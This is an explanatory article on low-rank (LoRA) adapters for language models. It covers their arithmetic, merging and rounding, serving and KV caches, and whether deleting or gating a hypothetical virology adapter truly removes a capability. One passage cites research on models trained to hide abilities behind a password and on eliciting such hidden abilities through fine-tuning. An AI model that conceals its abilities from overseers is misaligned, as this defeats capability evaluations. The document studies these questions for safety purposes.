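# Removing, gating and revoking low-rank adapters on a frozen language model

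## What a low-rank adapter is and what it means to remove, gate or revoke it

A low-rank adapter is a small set of new weights that a developer trains on top of a finished language model. Weights are the numbers by which a neural network multiplies its inputs, and a large model has billions of them. Full fine-tuning trains a model further to fit it to a task, which changes all of its weights and produces a second model of the same size. In *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing the original model, called the base model, and training only a small set of added weights.

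An adapter is a separate file, so it looks removable. In *Parametric Skills*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) call adapters "plug-and-play" because developers can add, remove or swap them without modifying the base model.

Suppose a company offers a general model to the public and trains a virology adapter for it to give hospital laboratories expert answers about viral genetics. Later the company concludes that the adapter also helps people who want to make a virus more dangerous. It wants to remove the adapter, or at least limit it to laboratories it has vetted. Whether it can do either depends on who has copies of which files and how much virology the base model learned in pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text.

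### The extra matrices

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the work in each layer is matrix multiplication: a vector x goes in and Wx comes out, where W is one of the layer's weight matrices. Hu and colleagues keep W fixed and add a second path beside it:

h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. A maps the k input numbers to r numbers, and B maps those to d numbers. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. A low rank restricts the update because BAx is a weighted sum of the same r columns of B for every input. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

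A two-dimensional example shows how attaching and detaching an adapter changes a layer's output. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and let the adapter have rank 1, with B = (1, 2) as a column and A = (0.5, 0) as a row. For the input x = (2, 1), Ax is 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 1, so BAx is (1, 2). With the adapter attached, the layer adds this to Wx = (2, 1) and outputs (3, 3). Detaching the adapter leaves W unchanged, and the layer outputs (2, 1).

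In practice, BA is multiplied by a scaling factor, usually α/r, where α is a constant the developer picks. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of how to train adapters well, uses α = 32 and explains the division by r. BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and the expected first training step is the same for each piece. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so roughly the same learning rate suits every rank. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (Kalajdzievski, 2023) objects that this division slows learning at high ranks, and divides by √r instead. The adapter's update is BA times whichever factor was used, so subtracting BA alone to remove the adapter would remove the wrong amount.

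A rank-r adapter on a matrix with k inputs and d outputs has r(k + d) weights, while the matrix itself has kd. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which has 32 layers with seven matrices each. At rank 16, the numbers of adapter weights in one layer are as follows.

| Matrices in one layer | Inputs + outputs of each | Adapter weights at rank 16 |
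|---|---|---|
| Attention query and output (2) | 4,096 + 4,096 | 262,144 |
| Attention key and value (2) | 4,096 + 1,024 | 163,840 |
| Feed-forward (3) | 4,096 + 14,336 | 884,736 |
| Total | | 1,310,720 |

Over 32 layers that makes 41,943,040 weights. At two bytes each (16-bit storage), the adapter file takes up about 84 MB, while the model needs about 16 GB. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the model at 8.03 billion parameters, so the adapter adds about half a percent. At rank 256, the same adapter would have about 0.67 billion weights. Thinking Machines count 0.70 billion for the same model at that rank, and an adapter on the final output layer would account for roughly the difference. Adapters can also be a much smaller share of the model. Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices of GPT-3, at rank 4, and got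 a 35 MB file for a 350 GB model.

### Attached and merged adapters

A server can keep an adapter attached, computing Wx and BAx separately and adding the results, or it can merge the adapter, computing W′ = W + BA once and using W′ from then on. In the small example, W′ has the rows (1.5, 0) and (1, 1), and it turns (2, 1) into (3, 3) in a single multiplication. The adapter's contribution can't be determined from W′ alone.

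Merging saves time on every request. Hu and colleagues point out that anyone who still has B and A can reverse it by subtracting BA to recover W, although rounding in the stored numbers can make the recovery inexact. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the manual page for a widely used adapter library, describes two merge commands. The first keeps the adapter weights, so a separate command can undo the merge. The second drops them from memory, and according to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the user then has a basic model and can no longer unmerge or disable the adapter.

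Attached adapters let an operator serve many customers from one base model. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a manual page for an open-source program that runs models, describes the usual arrangement. The server holds one base model and several adapters, each request names the model to use, and the server handles requests for the base model and the adapters in parallel. A virology request and a request for a cake recipe can therefore pass through the same copy of W at the same time, with the extra path open for only one of them. An operator can load and unload adapters while the server runs, but the manual warns that this feature carries security risks and should be used only in an isolated, fully trusted environment.

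An attached adapter can also affect data stored outside the weights. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the attention part of a layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which the model uses again for every later token. Servers store these vectors in the KV cache. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) explains that this lets the server process only the newest token. If an adapter was attached while the server processed a conversation, the stored keys and values generally reflect that adapter, and detaching it from the weights does not change them.

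*LiveLoRA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for adapters that developers update mid-conversation, where continuing with the old cache mixes two versions of the model. Processing the whole conversation again fixes this, but it took 919 milliseconds for a history of about 32,700 tokens on a 3-billion-parameter model. The paper's shortcut, for adapters that sit only in the model's final block, took 18 milliseconds. *Activated LoRA* (2025) avoids part of the problem with adapters that switch on partway through a text. The base model can reuse the cache from before that point, but it has to recompute the cache for anything the adapter generated afterwards. Recomputing costs money, which gives companies a reason to share one cache among several adapters. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) examines how much of their quality ordinary adapters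 keep when a server does this. A company that shares a cache this way and deletes its virology adapter has to clear the cache too.

### Removing, gating and revoking

Removing an adapter means taking it out of the computation for every request. Gating it means the server uses it only for requests that pass a check. Revoking it means ending someone's existing ability to use it, including through copies they hold.

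Han, Du and colleagues (2024), in *SLIM*, write down a switch that makes the first two precise. Leaving out a constant term, their formula is

y = (W + R·BA)x, with R equal to 0 or 1.

Removal sets R to 0 for everybody, and gating lets R vary with the request. Revocation concerns who possesses B and A, which the formula doesn't represent. Han and colleagues wanted to stop adapters from degrading a model's general abilities, rather than control access. Since users cannot reasonably set a switch for each instruction, the researchers trained a router to set it based on how closely an input resembles the adapter's training data. A company vetting laboratories needs a gate that checks who is asking instead.

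In the virology case, each operation can succeed while the others fail. If the company deletes the adapter from its servers, removal is complete, but a hospital that had already downloaded the file still runs it on its own copy of the base model, with no gate or revocation in effect. If the company keeps the adapter and checks credentials, the gate works because unvetted accounts now get the plain base model. But the adapter is still on the server, and a researcher who saved the file before being removed from the approved list still has it. If the company closes the account of one laboratory that only ever used the hosted service, revocation works for that laboratory. But the adapter still runs for everyone else, and a stranger with another laboratory's stolen password still gets through the gate.

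Software commands with similar names also differ in how final they are. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* distinguishes disabling an adapter, which leaves it in memory ready for use, from deleting it. vLLM has a command to unload an adapter, but it also has an optional plug-in that looks in a folder whenever a request names an adapter the server has not loaded. With that plug-in, the next request for the virology adapter would reload it if its file were still in the folder.

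### Three senses of "gone"

People who say that a capability is gone may mean that the weights are back to their original values, which anyone with a copy of the original model can check by comparing them. With an attached adapter, the base weights W ordinarily match without being restored, because they never changed. Hugging Face's manual lists exceptions. Some ways of initialising an adapter alter the base weights before training starts. Developers can also choose to train the base model's biases (constants that a layer adds to its output), in which case disabling the adapter does not restore the base model's outputs.

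A second meaning is exact restoration, in which the model gives the same output as the base model on every input. No finite set of test questions can establish this, so the argument for it has to rest on how the outputs are computed. The same weights, run by the same software with no leftover cache, produce the same outputs apart from small numerical differences between ways of carrying out the arithmetic. The outputs can also be restored without deleting the adapter. If the gate blocks an account from using the virology adapter, that account gets exactly the base model's answers, even though the server still holds the adapter file.

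The third meaning, capability absence, is that the model cannot do the task even after a stated amount of fine-tuning meant to restore the ability. The claim must specify the amount because somebody with enough virology data and computing power could teach almost any capable model the subject from scratch.

Exact restoration returns the base model with whatever virology ability it had, so it does not guarantee capability absence. An ability that the base model has but does not show under ordinary prompting is a latent capability. Fine-tuning that brings out such an ability is elicitation, and fine-tuning that supplies an ability the model lacked is teaching. If the company's adapter mostly elicited, the next person can bring out the same skill in the restored model with another 84 MB of weights. If the adapter taught, deleting it removes much more, so it matters how much an adapter of this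 size can teach. Capability absence is also possible without exact restoration, since a company could damage a model until it could no longer do virology, or much else, which would leave it very different from the base.

### Who holds the files

What the company can do also depends on where the weights are.

| Who holds what | Remove | Gate | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider hosts everything and users only exchange text with it | The provider can | The provider can | The provider can, by closing access |
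| The user holds the base model and the adapter as separate files | Only the user can | The check runs on the user's machine, and the user can delete it | The provider would have to disable every copy |
| The user holds a merged model | The user needs the original base model, or the adapter in order to subtract it | No separate part remains to switch off | The provider would have to disable every copy of the whole model |

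A provider that hosts the adapter controls it and can revoke a laboratory's access, but cannot take back the answers the laboratory has already saved.

A separate adapter file contains only the adapter's own weights and does nothing without the base model. A company that has never released its base model can therefore stop users from running adapter files they already have by withholding that model. This would do little to stop people using an adapter for an openly published model such as Llama, since they can get the base model elsewhere and may well have it already.

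A merged model works without a separate copy of the base model. Hugging Face suggests merging when recipients have no access to the base model, though the merged file is full size, about 16 GB instead of 84 MB for the Llama example. Anyone who has the original base model can subtract its weights from the merged model's to recover the adapter's update. In the two-dimensional example, the difference has the rows (0.5, 0) and (1, 0), which is exactly BA, and standard linear algebra can split a low-rank matrix into two small factors with the same product. Rounding makes the result somewhat inexact in a real model, but the recipient of a merged virology model built on a public base can still recover a close copy of the adapter.

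## How much capability a small adapter can carry

Deleting an adapter removes only what training stored in it, so the adapter's size limits how much information the model can lose. In 2026, researchers shrank adapters to a few bytes and still got large improvements in mathematics. Most of that ability must therefore have been in the base model already.

### An adapter of 13 numbers

Even at rank 1, an ordinary adapter on every matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 2.6 million weights, because A needs one weight for each of a layer's inputs and B needs one for each output. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) got below this limit with TinyLoRA, a method they describe in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*.

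TinyLoRA starts from the base model's own matrices. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits a matrix W into directions ranked by how strongly W amplifies them. TinyLoRA keeps the top r directions in three frozen matrices, U, Σ and V, and puts a small r × r matrix R between them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains R itself, which takes r² numbers for each matrix in the model. TinyLoRA instead builds R from random matrices P₁ to Pᵤ:

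R = v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ

The developer draws the P matrices at random before training and never changes them. Training adjusts only the multipliers v₁ to vᵤ, which different adapted matrices in the model can share. If they all share a single multiplier, the whole adapter has one trainable number, and changing it shifts every adapted matrix at once in a direction fixed by the random draw.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school-level word problems. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, a program rewarded those with exactly the right final answer, and an algorithm called GRPO made the better solutions in each group more likely. Before this training, the model solved 76% of the test problems. With 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes at two bytes each, it solved 91%, and with 120 it solved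 95%.

The size of this gain depends on the baseline. In the paper's results on harder tests, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure that Morris and colleagues took from an earlier study. Against that baseline, 13 parameters add about 4 points instead of 15, so much of the 15-point gain may come from fitting the model to a particular prompt and answer format.

The harder tests leave more room to improve. For these, the researchers trained on a more difficult set of 8,523 problems. The results below are percentages of problems solved.

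| Test | No training | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training the whole model, and training 196 gave 87%. Single rows are noisy; AIME 2024, for example, has only 30 problems, so a score of 3.3% is one correct answer.

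### Why supervised training needs a larger update

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions, did much worse at these sizes, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues found that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning gives the model much less information to absorb than supervised training does. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own text, and the only new information from outside is the reward, which carries at most one bit per answer, enough to settle one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Four answers to each of 7,500 problems, over three passes through the data, give at most 90,000 bits. Features of the answers unrelated to the reward vary at random, so their effects tend to cancel out. In supervised training, a written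 solution may have hundreds of tokens, and the model is pushed towards all of them, including the author's phrasing, because nothing marks which ones matter. Thinking Machines make a similar count and estimate that reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token when answers run to thousands of tokens.

Morris and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and note that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, have since compared supervised training with GRPO. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with each method, reaching about 94% accuracy both times, and measured how much better it predicted its training answers than comparable new ones. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and GRPO stored about 57.

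They also planted random secret codes in another training set, so that the model could answer some questions only by memorising the codes. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% in the eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a code and so hardly ever earned a reward for one. This kind of training can strengthen an answer only if the model already produces it sometimes.

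### What 26 bytes can hold

TinyLoRA's 26 trained bytes hold 208 bits, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. Its frozen parts come from the base model and from random draws made before training, so everything the adapter learned from the word problems has to fit in those 208 bits. In effect, training picked one of at most 2²⁰⁸ possible models. An adapter this small can't hold a course in arithmetic, let alone competition mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change. Learning to write longer answers, for example, may take very few parameters, and it helps a good deal in mathematics.

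The effect varies between models, which fits this explanation. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five, though it reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500. They note that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) reran the method on ten models from four families and report that on Qwen2.5 it keeps most of the gain from full fine-tuning. A tiny adapter seems to work only when the base model is very close to doing the task, so its failure doesn't show that the base model lacks the ability.

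Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* covers more kinds of task and uses a cruder method, training a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands, still far fewer than an ordinary adapter has.

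### Measuring elicitation and teaching

Accuracy alone can't distinguish elicitation from teaching. A model may fail a virology test because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but misunderstands what the test requires. In either case, it can pass after fine-tuning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) proposes measuring how much useful information the model absorbs during fine-tuning.

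Their measure treats prediction as compression. If a model gives the correct answer probability p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits to send, so an answer with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 costs 3. Suppose Alice has a set of training questions with answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have the same model. Alice sends the answers one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress them. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, so later answers get cheaper as the model improves. Excess description length (EDL) is the total that Alice sends, minus what the same number of new answers would cost with the finished model:

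EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here n is the number of examples, and ℓ is the model's loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ before it trains on that example. L_test is the finished model's average loss on questions it has not seen. The difference is the information the parameters absorbed that helps with new questions. If the training answers are random, nothing in them helps with new questions, so the expected EDL is zero however thoroughly the model memorises them.

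Comparing a model's scores before and after training doesn't show how much information it absorbed. In a hypothetical case, two models both start at 5 bits per answer and fall steadily to 1, one over 10 examples and the other over 1,000. Their scores improve equally, but the faster model absorbs about 20 bits and the slower one about 2,000.

Donoway and colleagues work through simplified cases of both kinds. In the elicitation case, a learner starts with eight equally likely ideas of what the task requires. If each idea predicts a different answer to some question, a single example of that question with its correct answer shows which idea is right and supplies 3 bits. Further examples add no information, so EDL per example falls as the training set grows.

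Their model of teaching has K separate concepts. One example is enough to learn a concept, and each question about an unknown concept costs Δ extra bits. After n examples drawn at random, the expected EDL is

KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

For 1,000 separate facts about viral genes at 10 bits each, the formula gives these values.

| Training examples | Total EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
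| 100 | 47 | 0.5 |
| 1,790 | 5,300 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 |

After 100 examples the model still lacks most of the facts, so it does little better on new questions than before training. EDL per example rises as the model learns more of the subject, peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept, and then falls because new examples mostly repeat old facts. An early rise in EDL per example is therefore a sign of teaching, while a fall from the start is a sign of elicitation.

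In experiments with real models, *Bits That Count* found the two patterns across several model families and kinds of task. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching, and sometimes a single example was enough. The paper also describes an intervention that supports a causal link, in which teaching a model multiplication beforehand turned a later task from teaching into elicitation and cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

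A model may learn to write "The answer is" before it learns anything about the subject, which can distort the early part of the curve. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the answer. The measure also depends on the training algorithm. The theory covers supervised training, so it would need to be extended to apply to TinyLoRA's reinforcement learning runs.

### When rank becomes the limit

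An ordinary adapter has millions of parameters and can teach a model new things as well as elicit what it can already do, but researchers have disagreed about how much it can teach. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that adapters generally learned less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's other abilities. Adapters that learned more tended to forget more. According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Biderman and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning makes changes whose rank is 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter allows, though another 2024 study found that adding rank hardly affected the loss (the model's prediction error).

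Thinking Machines explained much of this disagreement in 2025. They compared ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case, which for adapters was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. On instruction-following and reasoning datasets of moderate size, high-rank adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then learned more slowly, and this happened sooner at lower ranks. Placement also mattered, as an adapter with 0.25 billion weights on the attention matrices did worse than one with 0.24 billion on the feed-forward matrices. Thinking Machines accept that adapters fall behind when the dataset is as large as those used in pretraining.

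Tan and colleagues measured how many bits an adapter can store by training adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction has to come from storage. On a very small model, adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, against 3.95 for full fine-tuning. At 2 bits, a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model would hold about 10 MB, nearly 400,000 times as much as the 13-parameter adapter could. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model they tested had 1.5 billion parameters. Adapters on a frozen model with random weights stored just as much once training could also rescale the model's outputs, so an adapter can store data without relying on the base model's knowledge.

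Adapters reach the limit of reliable recall much sooner. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught adapters a phone book of invented names and numbers. At any given rank, accuracy dropped once the book grew long enough, and it dropped earliest at low ranks. A single large adapter could not reliably recall a phone book of 64,000 tokens, but several small adapters with the same total number of parameters could, provided that each held part of the book and the right one was always active.

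Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so a token carries at most 17 bits and the whole 64,000-token phone book less than 0.14 MB. At 2 bits per parameter, even a rank-2 adapter on every matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Llama could store 1.3 MB, so the obstacle was probably training more than capacity. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* supports this with its finding that trained adapters often use far fewer dimensions than their rank allows. The paper hypothesizes that training has trouble finding better solutions.

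Other 2026 experiments also show that learning new knowledge takes enough rank, but their results differ on how far more rank helps. In *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), the rank had to roughly double each time the number of documents doubled, although the study had only 99 documents and ran each experiment once. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter model on questions about events before and after its training cutoff. The smallest adapters scored slightly below full training, and larger ones matched or slightly beat it. In *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the rank lowered the loss only to a floor, whereas using a larger base model kept helping.

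Most of this work tests facts, which are easier to count than skills. EDL can measure both. Donoway and colleagues report that when a model is learning something new, adapters fall clearly behind full fine-tuning once they have to absorb more than about 1 bit per trainable parameter. For the rank-16 Llama adapter, that is about 42 million bits, or 5 MB, which could be enough to teach a model a great deal about virology.

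### What deletion takes away

The base models in the phone-book experiment had not been trained on the invented names, so deleting the adapter removes the numbers. Clever prompting or a little fine-tuning can't recover them from the base model, and restoring them requires the phone book. The same is true of deleting a skill taught through an adapter.

Deleting an adapter that elicited a skill only hides the skill. Someone who never had the adapter can bring the skill out with a new one, sometimes using very little compute. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries out values for a few parameters and counts correct answers. Averaged over their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the search passed reinforcement learning's final accuracy after about 2,000 answers, compared with the 101,000 that reinforcement learning had used. The search needs no more memory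 than running the model and fits on a single 24 GB graphics card. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, tested models that had been trained to hide abilities behind a password. Fine-tuning worked best of the methods they tried for recovering those abilities without the password.

A real virology adapter would probably do some of both. It might teach the model about recently sequenced strains missing from its pretraining data, and also get it to apply what it had learned from textbooks about how mutations affect a virus. Deleting the adapter removes the data on the new strains, but the model can still reason about mutations if someone elicits that ability again, so deletion does little if the company was worried about that reasoning.

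Before relying on deletion to remove an ability, the company can check whether the base model already had it by training much smaller adapters for the same task. If a few hundred parameters recover most of the improvement, the ability was largely in the base model, and a stranger could elicit it too. If they recover little, the result is less informative, because Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters but kept improving as its adapters grew well past a few hundred. The company could then measure EDL per example on training sets of increasing size. An early rise would suggest that the adapter had taught the model something new.

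## Detaching an adapter from an unchanged base model

Detaching an adapter should bring back exactly the model that existed before, including any latent capability it had. The argument for this does not depend on what the adapter learned. It has four premises:

- The base weights never changed.
- The computation skips the adapter's term altogether, rather than making it small.
- The model reuses nothing that it computed with the adapter attached.
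- The software runs with the same numerical settings as before.

If all four conditions hold, the computer performs the same operations on the same numbers in the same order as it would for the base model, so the outputs match bit for bit. Ordinary engineering choices can violate any of these conditions.

### Checking the base weights

Besides using unusual initialisation or training biases, a developer can change more than the low-rank matrices by using Hugging Face's library to train and save whole modules. The developer then has to remove those modules along with the adapter. Later training with the adapter attached can also change the base weights.

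A developer can check for all of this by comparing every base weight with an original copy. Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) did so after every training run in *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* and found that no base weight had changed. They also kept the adapter's weights out of the base model's list of parameters, so a saved copy of the base could not include any of them.

### Skipping the adapter's term

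An operator could switch an adapter off by multiplying its output by zero. This usually leaves the base model's computation unchanged, since h + 0·A(h) = h, but the processor still runs the adapter. If a value in the adapter's output has overflowed to infinity, multiplying it by zero gives "not a number" (NaN), which can spread through the rest of the computation.

For text before the adapter's starting point, the vLLM extension in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* computes both the base output and the adapted output, multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0, and adds them. This gives the base output as long as the adapted values are finite, but an infinite or NaN value multiplied by 0 gives NaN. Returning the base output without running the adapter avoids this problem.

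Tonmoy and colleagues built adapters that work this way. They started with a frozen 2-billion-parameter embedding model, which turns texts, images and videos into vectors for search. Companies store large numbers of these vectors, and any change to the model makes new vectors inconsistent with old ones. The researchers wanted to add audio without changing the vectors for anything else. Their adapters are not LoRA adapters. Each is a small network with a nonlinear step, attached after one of the model's 28 layers. If h is the layer's output, the rule is

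h ← h + A(h) if the input contains audio, and h ← h otherwise.

The software applies this rule through a hook, a function it calls after each layer. If the gate is closed, the hook returns the layer's output before any adapter arithmetic. No adapter weight or intermediate value enters the computation, so the model performs the same operations on the same weights as the base model. This holds however long the adapter trains, because training changes only the part the hook skips. Many other methods, including LoRA, start an adapter at zero, which guarantees a match with the base model only until training begins.

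The researchers also tested whether their code matched the proof. They ran the same text and images through the released model with the hooks attached and with them removed, and the outputs were identical bit for bit. They then trained a second set of adapters for thermal images, loaded both sets together and tried one input of each kind. Text, ordinary images and video gave exactly the base model's outputs, and audio gave exactly the outputs of a model with only the audio adapters. With the thermal gate open, the output for a thermal image differed from the base model's by up to 0.10, so the exact matches were not due to the thermal adapters having no effect. The sample was small, but the proof covers the other inputs and the tests only had to catch mistakes in the code.

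The guarantee applies only when every gate is closed. If a prompt combines text with an audio clip, the adapters change how the model processes the text too. The researchers did not test inputs that open both gates, or any other base model. The gates also depend on the surrounding code. A thermal image reaches the model in the same format as a colour photograph, and the software can't tell them apart by content, so the function that handles thermal images has to open the thermal gate and close it afterwards. The released software raises an error if someone processes an ordinary image while the audio gate is open, but has no such check for the thermal gate.

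The proof does not depend on the adapter's shape, so it also covers a LoRA adapter that the software bypasses in the same way. Servers that hold many adapters already skip them for some requests, but Tonmoy and colleagues point out that these systems come with no claim or test that they match the base model exactly on those requests.

### A study that measured recovery

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, compared unloading an adapter with trying to undo direct changes to a model's weights. The study measures the difference between two models by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities they give to each possible output and is zero only if those probabilities are the same. It then defines a recoverability factor:

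RF = 1 − KL(original, after rollback) / KL(original, adapted)

If adaptation produces a divergence of 2 and rollback reduces it to 0.5, RF is 0.75. Exact recovery gives 1.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In one condition, Konduru trained only an adapter and rolled back by unloading it. In the other, Konduru changed the base weights directly and attempted rollback without a saved copy of the originals. Unloading the adapter brought the divergence below 10⁻⁶, for an RF of 1. After direct changes, the smaller model's divergence was 0.17 for the mildest change and 14.7 for the strongest, and Konduru reports an RF of 0 in every case.

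Konduru's comparison adds little to the algebra. The adapter condition had a saved copy of the original model, the untouched base weights, and the other condition had none. Without a copy to load, the reset left the divergence unchanged, so the zero recovery follows from the design. If Konduru had kept a copy in that condition too, loading it would have restored the model just as exactly. The advantage of an adapter is that the operator can restore the original model without storing a second full-size one.

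Some of the figures also conflict. A later comparison lists the recoverability of direct weight changes as 30% at 1.5 billion parameters, 40% at 3 billion and 10% at 7 billion, instead of zero. One of the values Konduru reports for a related measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 9.63, but by the study's own formula it cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Recovery also supposedly became exact once an "elimination rate" reached 0.6. If that rate is the share of the adapter removed, there should be no such threshold algebraically, because the remaining 40% would still affect the output.

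Comparing output probabilities is a useful way to test an unloading procedure because it can expose a leftover bias or an old cache even when neither changes the few answers someone reads.

### Merged adapters and rounding

Merging an adapter changes the base weights. Subtracting BA would recover them if computers stored numbers exactly, but developers usually store model weights in a 16-bit format such as bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. The bfloat16 numbers on either side of 1.0 are 0.99609375 and 1.0078125.

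Suppose a base weight is 1.0, the adapter adds 0.003, and each result is rounded to bfloat16. The sum, 1.003, is closer to 1.0 than to the next available number, 1.0078, so merging stores 1.0 and the adapter's contribution to this weight is lost. Subtracting 0.003 to restore the base weight then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.99609. The weight is now off by about 0.0039, which is more than the adapter's own update. The table adds two other cases with the same rounding.

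| Original weight | Adapter's update | After merging | After subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.99609 |
| 1.0 | 0.005 | 1.00781 | 1.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.00311 | 0.000107 |

An update of 0.005 happens to come out correctly. The weight of 0.0001 comes back about 7% too large, because bfloat16 stores larger numbers more coarsely and the merged value is about 30 times larger than the original. The merged file doesn't show which weights will come back correctly. A 32-bit format makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them, and they can accumulate when an operator merges and subtracts many adapters in turn. Huang and colleagues' method for updating caches avoids a similar build-up by starting each update from stored base values rather than from the previous result.

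Restoring the base model exactly after merging an adapter requires a copy of the original weights. The company can download the same version of an openly published model such as Llama again, but it has to save a copy of its own model before merging.

### Numerical settings

Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of additions. In bfloat16, (1 + 0.003) + 0.003 gives 1.0, while 1 + (0.003 + 0.003) gives 1.0078. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order depending on which low-level routine it uses and how many requests it handles at once. Even without an adapter, the base model can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same prompt, especially on a shared server where other people's requests make up the rest of the batch. For this reason, Tonmoy and colleagues claim bit-for-bit equality only when the weights, number format, routines and batch are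 the same.

These differences occasionally change an answer. In a control run for *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, a model reused a cache computed by the same adapter, which should have made no difference. Across 120 mathematics problems, reuse corrected two wrong answers and introduced one error. Huang and colleagues compared two equivalent ways of rebuilding a cache and found next-token scores up to 0.125 apart in bfloat16. In a separate 32-bit test, the largest difference after a rebuild was about 0.00002.

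To check whether it has fully detached a virology adapter, a company should run the detached model, and run an untouched base model twice, all under the same settings. The two untouched runs show how much the outputs vary without any adapter. If the detached model's outputs differ from the untouched model's by more than that, it would suggest that something from the adapter is still in use.

### Caches left from before the change

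Detaching an adapter leaves the keys and values computed with it in the KV cache. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of keeping an old cache after the adapter changes. With the old keys and values, a 3-billion-parameter model's most likely next token differed from the correct one in 8% to 17% of comparisons, and in 35% in a stress test with 100 updates. After they rebuilt the cache, the most likely token matched every time when both runs used the same attention code. The updates were random numbers in the model's last block, so the experiment shows that an old cache can change a model's output, but not how often it would with a trained virology adapter.

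vLLM avoids this kind of mix-up by labelling the cache. It divides the stored keys and values into blocks and gives each full block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens, the previous block's hash and some extra information. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* lists adapter IDs among the extras. For the base model, the adapter field is empty.

Suppose a laboratory sends a long paper on influenza to the virology adapter, and someone else then sends the same paper to the base model. Although the tokens match, the hashes differ from the first block onwards, so the server computes a new cache for the base model. Operators can separate users further with a salt, an extra value in the first block's hash. According to vLLM's *prefix caching*, only requests with the same salt can then share blocks.

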